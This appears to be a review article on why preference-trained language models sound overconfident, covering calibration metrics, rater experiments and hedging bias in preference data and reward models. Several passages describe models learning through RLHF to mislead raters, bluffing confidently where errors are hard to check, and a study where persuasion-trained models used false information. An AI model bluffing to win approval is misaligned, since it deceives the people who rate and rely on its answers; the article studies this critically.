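# Rewarded assertiveness and overconfidence in preference-trained language models

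## What overconfidence is and two explanations of it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn one into a chat assistant by training it further, partly on the choices of people who compare its answers. The resulting assistants are often overconfident, meaning that the confidence they express is higher than the share of their answers that are right. One possible explanation is that people prefer answers that sound confident, in which case training on their choices could make a model sound confident about everything, including its mistakes.

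Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila, and the model answers Luganville. It could say "I'm not certain, but maybe it's Luganville", "It's Luganville" or "I'm sure it's Luganville". All three contain the same error. The hedge, meaning wording that signals doubt, gives the rater (a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges answers) a reason to look the answer up, and perhaps a reason to mark it down as unhelpful. The strengthener "I'm sure" offers assurance without evidence. The plain statement contains neither a hedge nor a strengthener, and one might expect people to read it as neutral.

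People seem to rely on plain answers almost as much as on answers that express certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the source of the Luganville example, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on openings that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones nearly as often, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones. These participants were users deciding what to trust, and raters choosing the better of two answers might behave differently. Assertiveness here means how sure an answer sounds, whether or not it is right. Given this result, a model that only drops its hedges counts as more assertive, even if it never writes "I'm sure".

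### From base model to assistant

Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his presidency and stops.

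Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In preference training, which comes next, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The raters' tastes reach the language model through these scores, without anyone needing to read the new answers.

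Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces both the reward model and the raters with a program that checks the model's answer to, say, a mathematics problem and gives a reward only if it is correct.

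*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order and published the model after each stage, so other researchers can check which stage changed its confidence. But Lambert describes several recipes from 2026 in which developers train multiple specialist models and then have one final model learn from all of them. With these recipes, it would be harder to trace a change in the final model's confidence to a single stage.

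### Three things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three quantities, and a model can be overconfident in one of them and fine in another.

Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. For answers longer than one token, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71. Taking the root keeps an answer from scoring low merely because it is long. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of the token "true".

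Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early study, let the model give either a number, such as "61%", or a phrase, such as "medium confidence". This answer is also generated text, and the procedure doesn't ensure that it matches the token probabilities.

A model also expresses confidence through the wording of its answer, in the hedges and strengtheners that a user sees without asking. To compare this wording with accuracy, researchers have to turn it into a number. For example, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes scoring "I am not very sure" as 0.3, using a fixed rule or a second model. The score therefore depends partly on how it is assigned. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*,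 Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a second model as the judge. Small models often failed to follow instructions, and the judge scored their muddled replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, which made the small models' wording look like a better guide to their errors than it was.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions. For this one model and set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 by P(True) and 0.46 by stated percentage. Some of the difference comes from the set-up. They asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options, three of which are always wrong, so a habit of stating high percentages greatly increases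 the gap.

The three quantities are related, though. Across 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that those with well-calibrated stated numbers tended to have well-calibrated wording too. (They asked for both in one prompt, which may account for some of the agreement.) It is not settled which quantity is the best guide to accuracy. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies in which token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, while Tao and colleagues got the best results from wording. A finding that "the model became more confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three the researchers measured.

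### Measuring the gap

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it holds with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

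ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the number overall.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 42 of them (70%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The model is overconfident in both groups, but the formula ignores the direction of the gaps, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE.

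A more serious flaw of ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Our model got 64 of its 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 64%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about constant confidence in general. For this reason, many researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. As *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, the Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

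In the example the Brier score is 0.25, the same as the model would get by claiming 50% every time. Claiming 64% every time would give 0.230. If the model kept its two groups but claimed their true rates, 70% and 55%, it would score 0.225. So the model's confidence did help distinguish better answers from worse ones, but its overconfidence more than cancelled the benefit.

A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation across models between ECE and AUROC for confidence expressed in wording.

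Averages can also hide the most harmful errors, so Huang and colleagues count wrong answers with a token probability of at least 0.95. A system that refers doubtful answers to a person will catch a wrong answer given with 35% confidence but miss one given with 95% confidence.

### Learning to convince, or a shift that came along with training

Most studies find chat models worse calibrated than the base models they came from. Two explanations compete for why.

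The persuasion explanation is that models learned to sound sure because it wins raters' approval, and that they do so in the cases where it does. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues for a general version, without an experiment, in which training produces what looks like knowledge because raters reward it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) offers a testable version. It distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried rater approves it, and what score it gets from a reward model that imitates such raters. Training directly raises only the score. If raters tend to miss errors in assertive answers, the reward model can learn the same weakness, and training will then favour answers that exploit it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each update makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

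Wen and colleagues derive a test from this. If a model has learned to convince raters, their approval should rise more than its correctness does, and they should accept more of its wrong answers. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues count wrongly accepted answers only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after RLHF.

Two further predictions follow from this explanation. A confident wrong answer loses to a correct one when the rater can easily check it, but it may win when checking is hard. Assertiveness should therefore grow most on answers that are wrong and hard to check. It should also depend on who does the rating, since different people are fooled by different things. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for shifting a receiver's belief. After 100 training steps, models trained against a neutral receiver used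 false information at a rate of 0.73, while those trained against a stubborn one did so at a rate of nearly 1.0. Ordinary preference training does not explicitly reward persuasion, so the experiment illustrates the second prediction without testing it.

According to the side-effect explanation, overconfidence is a general shift in style or probability that training causes incidentally, not a way of convincing anyone. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, however wide the gap already is. Huang and colleagues argue that long training of this kind can drive the model's probabilities to extremes, even on answers it has no knowledge to support. The raters supply the pairs, but the push towards extremes comes from the loss formula and would exist whatever the raters preferred. SFT could have a similar effect if the example answers are mostly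 plain statements, because the model would learn to write plain statements even on topics it knows little about.

If this explanation is right, the shift should be roughly uniform, as large on easily checked answers as on others. It should also appear after training without raters, such as RLVR, and one simple correction should undo most of it. For token probabilities, the standard candidate is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest fix for overconfident networks and often the most effective. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it doesn't change accuracy, because the ranking of the options stays the same.

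If each of the 100 questions from before had two options, dividing all the scores by 2 would turn 90% confidence into 75% and 60% into 55%. The ECE would drop from 0.14 to 0.03. No single divisor would fix a model that bluffed selectively, because one large enough to correct its bluffs would leave its honest answers underconfident.

Each of these tests has a confound. Models make more errors on hard questions, so even a uniform rise in confidence will produce a wider gap between confidence and accuracy there. Detecting selective bluffing requires comparing wrong answers that a rater could check with wrong answers that a rater could not. A failed correction is also weak evidence, because calibration may vary by subject for reasons unrelated to raters.

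### When raters reward a style

An intermediate case may be the most natural one. Raters like a confident style, the reward model learns to score it highly, and the language model adopts it for right and wrong answers alike. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. His examples of over-optimization, where the reward keeps climbing while real quality does not, include wordy, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful. In this case the raters' approval causes the overconfidence, as the persuasion explanation holds, but the model does not pick out the places where a bluff would work.

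| Observation | Selective persuasion | Rewarded style, used everywhere | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness rises most on wrong answers that are hard to check | Yes | No | No |
| The effect changes with the raters | Yes | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Approval rises more than correctness | Yes | Yes | Possible, if raters happen to like the result |
| The effect appears in training without raters | No | No | Yes |
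| One simple correction removes most of it | No | Probably | Yes |

The third row, approval outpacing correctness, is the most direct sign of a problem with feedback, but it is consistent with all three columns and so does not distinguish between them. The causes can also combine, as when one stage of training contributes a style that raters like and another contributes extreme probabilities.

It helps to separate two questions. The first is whether raters' approval caused the confident style. Evidence on this has to come from raters' choices, the reward models trained on them, and comparisons between training stages that use raters and stages that do not. The second is whether the model uses the style selectively, sounding most certain where raters are least able to detect a bluff. A yes to the first question would not settle the second. Answering the second takes experiments that vary how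 easily raters can check answers, and measurements of whether the model's wording departs from its own token probabilities where bluffing would be rewarded.

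## Raters miss errors in assertive answers: the Cohere experiment

If raters' approval makes models overconfident, raters must favour confident answers even when those answers are wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with paid crowdworkers. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which sells language models. One experiment measured which errors lower an answer's rating. The other changed how assertive the answers sounded and compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those the researchers found themselves.

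### Which errors cost an answer its rating

The prompts asked for product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles. Four models answered them: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's own Command. Their answers and the reference texts from the source datasets made up 900 outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, going off topic and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

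Hosking and colleagues then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the error marks and gives uninformative marks a weight of zero. Each remaining weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors and inconsistencies (misstating something in the prompt) lowered it much less. Four error types had a weight of zero, but they occurred in under 1% of outputs, so the regression had few examples from which to estimate their effect.

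The small weight for factual errors could mean that raters don't mind them or that they don't notice them. The people who gave the overall scores weren't told to check facts. The people who marked errors agreed less about factual mistakes than about anything else (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and noisy marks shrink a regression weight. So the result probably understates how much raters care about the mistakes they do see. Either way, a model trained on the scores gets only a small penalty for factual errors.

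To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, the experiment included some answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether a claim is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of an answer influences all their later judgements of it.

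### Changing the tone

In the second experiment, the researchers put a hidden instruction before every prompt except those in a baseline condition. One instruction was to sound cautious, defensive and unsure, like someone who doesn't know the subject. Another was to sound authoritative, assertive and persuasive, like someone very knowledgeable. Two more varied the complexity of the language. The same four models plus Llama 2 13B Chat produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity.

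A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer actually contains, so the researchers marked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used those marks as the estimate of the truth. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
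| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers reported far too few factual errors in every style of answer. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in baseline answers, less than a tenth in assertive ones, and a little over half in cautious ones.

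The crowdworkers' error marks also ranked the answers in the opposite order from the researchers' marks, with assertive answers as the most accurate and cautious ones as the least. The researchers found the fewest factual errors in the cautious answers and more in the assertive ones than in the baseline. Hosking and colleagues attribute the low count for cautious answers to their tendency to be shorter and so make fewer claims that could be wrong. Complexity, unlike assertiveness, barely affected the crowdworkers' factual error marks.

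Part of the undercount came from short checking times and the scoring rule. The instructions asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 for a pair of answers and median earnings were over £13 an hour. This implies that crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error each. Several people marked each answer and only the most common verdict counted, so an error that just one of them noticed was dropped from the data. Neither problem explains why assertive answers fared better than cautious ones, unless people skip the search when an answer sounds confident.

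### Weak points of the design

The "experts" in this comparison were Hosking and colleagues themselves. They knew the hypothesis and could not avoid noticing each answer's tone, so they may have looked harder for mistakes in the assertive answers. They concede that their judgments are not strictly unbiased.

The samples were also small, with 300 examples split over five conditions, or about 60 each. The researchers' percentages match 12 factual errors in 59 baseline answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Chance could easily produce the differences between these three rates. By a rough calculation, it could also explain why crowdworkers undercounted errors by more in assertive answers (22 percentage points) than in baseline ones (16). The difference between the undercounts for assertive and cautious answers (22 points and 5) is harder to attribute to chance.

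A bigger problem is that the cautious instruction changed more than the tone, raising the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from their main results and report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. But the remaining cautious answers may come from the prompts the models found easiest. Some of these answers also avoided the question. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Command said it knew little about that and offered to explain regular gin instead. An answer like this gives a poor first impression, which may be enough to make people report errors in it.

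Length is a further confound, since the crowdworkers may have trusted the cautious answers less partly because those answers were short. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, found that the length of an explanation affects how much people trust it.

### Does approval require assertiveness?

Across the outputs, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show the causal direction. People may score an answer higher because it is assertive, or find it assertive because it is good. The second is a serious possibility because the rating form headed this scale "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the answer was. Raters could therefore have given an answer a high score on this scale because it was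 correct and complete.

The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause because the researchers chose them. Assertive instructions raised quality scores only slightly, while cautious instructions produced the worst-rated answers. Raters therefore seem to punish doubt more than they reward extra certainty, although the doubtful answers in this experiment were also often less useful.

Finally, the paper claims that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. It bases this on the finding that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. But the two models come from different companies, have different base models and differ fourfold in size. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, although Command, unlike Llama 2, didn't write new answers during this training and learn from their scores. Both models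 had therefore learned from human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the test on equivalent base models.

The same data contain a sign against the claim that approval requires assertiveness. Command 52B reached a given quality score with less assertiveness than Llama 2, and it had the highest average quality of the five models, 3.72 compared with 3.52 for Llama 2. Raters can evidently like a model that doesn't sound especially sure of itself. (Command is Cohere's own product, so an independent check would be worth having.)

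### Confidence as a cue to knowledge

People may judge answers this way because of what psychologists call the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident speaker knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. They also thought this adviser was more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, that the adviser had made more correct calls.

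The heuristic has some basis with human speakers. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study that found an average within-person correlation of 0.48 between confidence and accuracy. They doubt that this carries over to eyewitnesses, who may fill in details they don't remember because they feel they ought to know them.

There is even less reason to expect it to hold for a model whose tone comes from a hidden instruction. Models also normally hedge less than people do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people giving advice used hedging words roughly 40% more often than models did. Someone who judges a model by human standards may therefore mistake its normal way of writing for unusual knowledge.

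People do abandon the heuristic when they have better information. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had participants judge two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. According to The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but reversed their judgment after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something they did earlier that day. An error damages a confident speaker's credibility more because it shows that the confidence was unjustified. In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a valid cue only when they lack other information, and judge by calibration once they have evidence of it.

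Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers never got that evidence. They saw answers from several unnamed models, and nobody told them afterwards which claims were false.

### What happens when the errors stay hidden

Jones, Wong and colleagues (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026) had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. They told the model which answer to argue for, so that over the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. Over the first four questions, the always-wrong assistant's success rate in changing students' minds fell from 56% to 35%, while the always-right assistant's rose from 80% to 95%.

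On the fifth question, which the students were unsure about, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded 61% of them, even though by then they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, the students didn't learn to distrust it at all. It persuaded them 48% of the time, while the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues didn't vary the model's tone, so their results concern trust in general and not assertiveness. But people paid to compare answers are usually in the same position as the participants without feedback, because they never find out whether the answer they preferred was wrong.

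A newer study, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), separates tone from content more cleanly than the hidden instructions did. A model wrote answers, then reworded them in a hedged and a strongly confident version with the same facts and level of detail. The 304 participants rated their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading one version. Plain answers moved them furthest towards the AI's position, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for strongly confident answers and 10.6 for hedged ones.

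Wu and colleagues showed only correct answers to factual questions, so their study doesn't test whether a confident tone hides mistakes. Their results do fit the pattern in the Cohere quality scores, where doubt lowered scores more than certainty raised them, and in the capital-city experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where people relied on plain answers nearly as often as on certain ones. Training a model on the approval of such people would reward dropping hedges much more than adding "I'm sure".

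Tone may also matter less when people have an explanation to judge. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer, and its effect depended considerably on the quality of the AI's explanation. This agrees with the finding that a witness's confidence matters most when people have little else to judge by.

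### Would better raters help?

Hosking and colleagues propose two remedies: using a selected pool of trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or having several raters judge each answer and combining their verdicts carefully. A cheaper remedy may be to have raters work through a list of errors before giving an overall score, since crowdworkers in their study who did this gave scores that tracked those errors more closely. However, a checklist helps only with errors that raters notice, and the crowdworkers in the tone experiment missed most of the factual mistakes even with a checklist.

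*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured how much voting and practice improve raters' accuracy. In the study, 475 crowdworkers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that the raters often went wrong on the same sentences. Those sentences may have been difficult to check, but a style that misleads everybody would have the same effect.

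Majority voting can make mistakes in assertive answers less likely to be caught than if a single rater checked them. If each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake, at least three of them will notice it only about 16% of the time.

Practice improved accuracy more than voting did. In a later round, after the same pool of people had gained experience, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time. But Jain and colleagues didn't vary how assertive the sentences were, so the practised raters may have become less swayed by assertiveness, or just better at finding errors in every style.

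Experts miss errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden test items with known answers, and four fifths of these items contained a planted error. The specialists were right on 60.8% of the test items, which means they misjudged roughly a quarter to a half of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds when they instead ruled on disputes in which AI systems challenged the existing verdicts and supplied evidence. The systems became more capable from round to round, so better challenges probably account for some of the gain.

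Help from an AI fact-checker can raise or lower raters' accuracy, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues gave some of their raters this help on the sentences the fact-checker was least sure about. Showing search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker also showed its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, raters adopted its mistakes and did worse on the sentences it got wrong than people with no help. After the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

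Studies conflict on whether choosing more thoughtful raters would help. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, resisted persuasion best. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that such people had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser.

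All these remedies assume that a correct verdict exists, but many prompts used in preference training may not have one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studies how certified mental health experts judged AI answers and argues that some of their disagreements come from coherent but different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores would hide such a disagreement without resolving it, and no later feedback could show that one of the experts was wrong.

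## Bias against hedged answers in preference data

The crowdworkers in the Cohere experiment rated answers for research, but developers train models on much larger collections of choices. A bias against hedged answers can shape a model only if those choices contain it. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the capital-city experiment, searched four public preference datasets for this bias. They started with finished models from 2023 and worked back towards the raters.

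### How models of 2023 worded their answers

Between June and November 2023, researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models: three of OpenAI's GPT models, three chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The questions came from MMLU, a test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects. The researchers asked each model every question with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt just asked the question, and the others also told the model to explain its reasoning, to say how certain it was, or to do both. The researchers then read samples of the answers, compiled a final list of 76 phrases that signalled certainty (strengtheners) and 105 that signalled doubt (hedges), and searched all the answers for them.

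When the prompt only asked the question, 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence. Asking for reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking how certain the model was raised it to about 65%. Across all prompts except the bare question, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a hedge. Much of the other confidence wording was in between, such as "I'm fairly certain". Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, while two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, did the reverse.

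Only 53% of answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of hedged answers and the 25% expected from guessing, so the wording carried some information. Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a strengthener. Together, these figures imply that roughly 45% of all answers were right, so answers with strengtheners were only about eight points more accurate than answers overall.

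*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a similar test on newer models, with examples in the prompt to get them to include a marker. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used a strengthener in English, it was wrong 11% of the time, compared with 47% for the 2023 models. But GPT-4o answered 81% of the questions correctly overall, so its answers with a strengthener were again only about eight points more accurate than its average. The accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models didn't differ significantly between strong and weak wording. The drop in confident errors seems to come mostly from GPT-4o's higher overall accuracy, with a much smaller contribution from better-matched wording.

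### Before and after RLHF

To find out where the preference for strengtheners came from, Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model davinci and the fine-tuned text-davinci-002 produced more hedges than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, produced more strengtheners than hedges. The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal. Zhou and colleagues concluded that RLHF introduces the preference for strengtheners.

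That is plausible, but the comparison does not control for several other differences. OpenAI did not publish the training data for the three GPT-3 models, and the models may differ in more than the use of RLHF. LLaMA-2's chat versions went through both SFT and RLHF, and the study included no version with SFT but not RLHF, so either stage could have caused the reversal. The models may also differ in accuracy, and less hedging is justified when a model is more accurate. Nearly all the prompts contained instructions, and a base model may respond to "provide your certainty level" very differently from a model trained to follow instructions.

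Zhou and colleagues tested whether extreme token probabilities alone explained the preference. They raised the sampling temperature to its maximum, which flattens the probabilities in the same way as temperature scaling. The models still used more strengtheners than hedges, and the researchers took this as a sign that calibrated wording and calibrated probabilities are separate problems. I would expect much the same result whether or not the problems are separate, because a higher temperature narrows the gaps between possible next words without changing their order.

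### Which answers the raters chose

The four datasets were OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and summaries with feedback, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and a set of synthetic instruction pairs, in which people may not have made all the choices. Zhou and colleagues expected more strengtheners in the chosen texts but found slightly more in the rejected ones. Hedges were also more common in the rejected texts.

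They then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". The table shows the model's average scores alongside the counts and the reliance rates from the capital-city experiment.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
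|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 | 10% |

The raters penalized hedging but did not reward strengtheners, which are phrases that express certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Strengtheners therefore had an advantage only when the alternative was a hedged text.

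This ordering could explain both habits of the 2023 models. They nearly always left out markers when the prompt only asked the question, and most of them used a strengthener rather than a hedge when told to include a marker.

The bias in the data is small. If the datasets hold equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters chose about 47% of the texts with a hedge and 48% of those with a strengthener. The reward model's scores for plain and hedged openings differ much more. The gap between the two averages implies, under the formula that links scores to choices, that a plain opening would be chosen over a hedged one more than 99% of the time. But the reward model was scoring unfinished sentences with no answer in them, which were probably rare in its training data, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how it would score real answers.

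The evidence also comes from separate training runs. OpenAssistant's reward model was not used to train the GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 models, so the study does not trace a single bias from a set of raters to a reward model and then to the language model trained with it.

Later papers often simplify the result. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite both Zhou and colleagues and a paper by Ibrahim and colleagues for raters' bias against uncertainty. The second is probably *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a position paper by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025). It contains no new data on raters and relies on Zhou and colleagues for the claim that "human raters often prefer confident-sounding responses regardless of correctness". If that is the paper cited, both citations rest on the same evidence.

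That wording also goes beyond the original finding. It is defensible if "confident-sounding" includes plain statements, which people do read as confident, but plain text was preferred to text with strengtheners. The counts don't account for correctness either. Zhou and colleagues may have encouraged the misreading, since they present the reward-model result under a heading with the phrase "biased towards certainty", although plain openings scored highest.

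### Were the hedged answers worse?

The counts don't show whether raters rejected hedged answers because of the hedge or because those answers were worse in other ways, but there are good reasons to suspect the second. In the MMLU test, hedged answers were right far less often than answers with strengtheners. The most common hedges there included "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know", which often come without an answer. If the preference data contain many such replies, some of the apparent bias against hedging comes from raters rejecting replies that didn't answer the question.

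Length could bias the counts in the other direction. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that raters tend to choose the longer of two answers, and a longer answer has more room for a hedge. This would make hedges more common among chosen answers and hide part of any penalty for hedging.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same complete answers in two wordings, "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They measured how often a right answer scored higher than an unhedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer lowered this rate by 22.6 percentage points on average.

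The OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested showed the smallest drop, 9.4 points, but it picked the right answer only about half the time even without a hedge. The drop ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer reward models.

A reward model that rewarded honesty would also score a wrong answer higher when it was hedged. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest of the five reward models, did this only 2.4% of the time on MMLU questions. An exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong options.

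Hedged wording alone is enough to lower a reward model's score, but this doesn't show that raters disliked the hedging. If hedged answers in the training data were usually worse for other reasons, a reward model could learn to treat a hedge as a sign of a bad answer, even if no rater had ever marked an answer down for hedging. The language model would then face the same pressure to drop its hedges as it would if raters preferred confident wording.

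Zhou and colleagues suggest that swapping the labels on some preference pairs might reduce overconfidence, though they warn that it could introduce new biases. If the hedged answers in those pairs were in fact worse, swapping the labels would also train the model to give worse answers.

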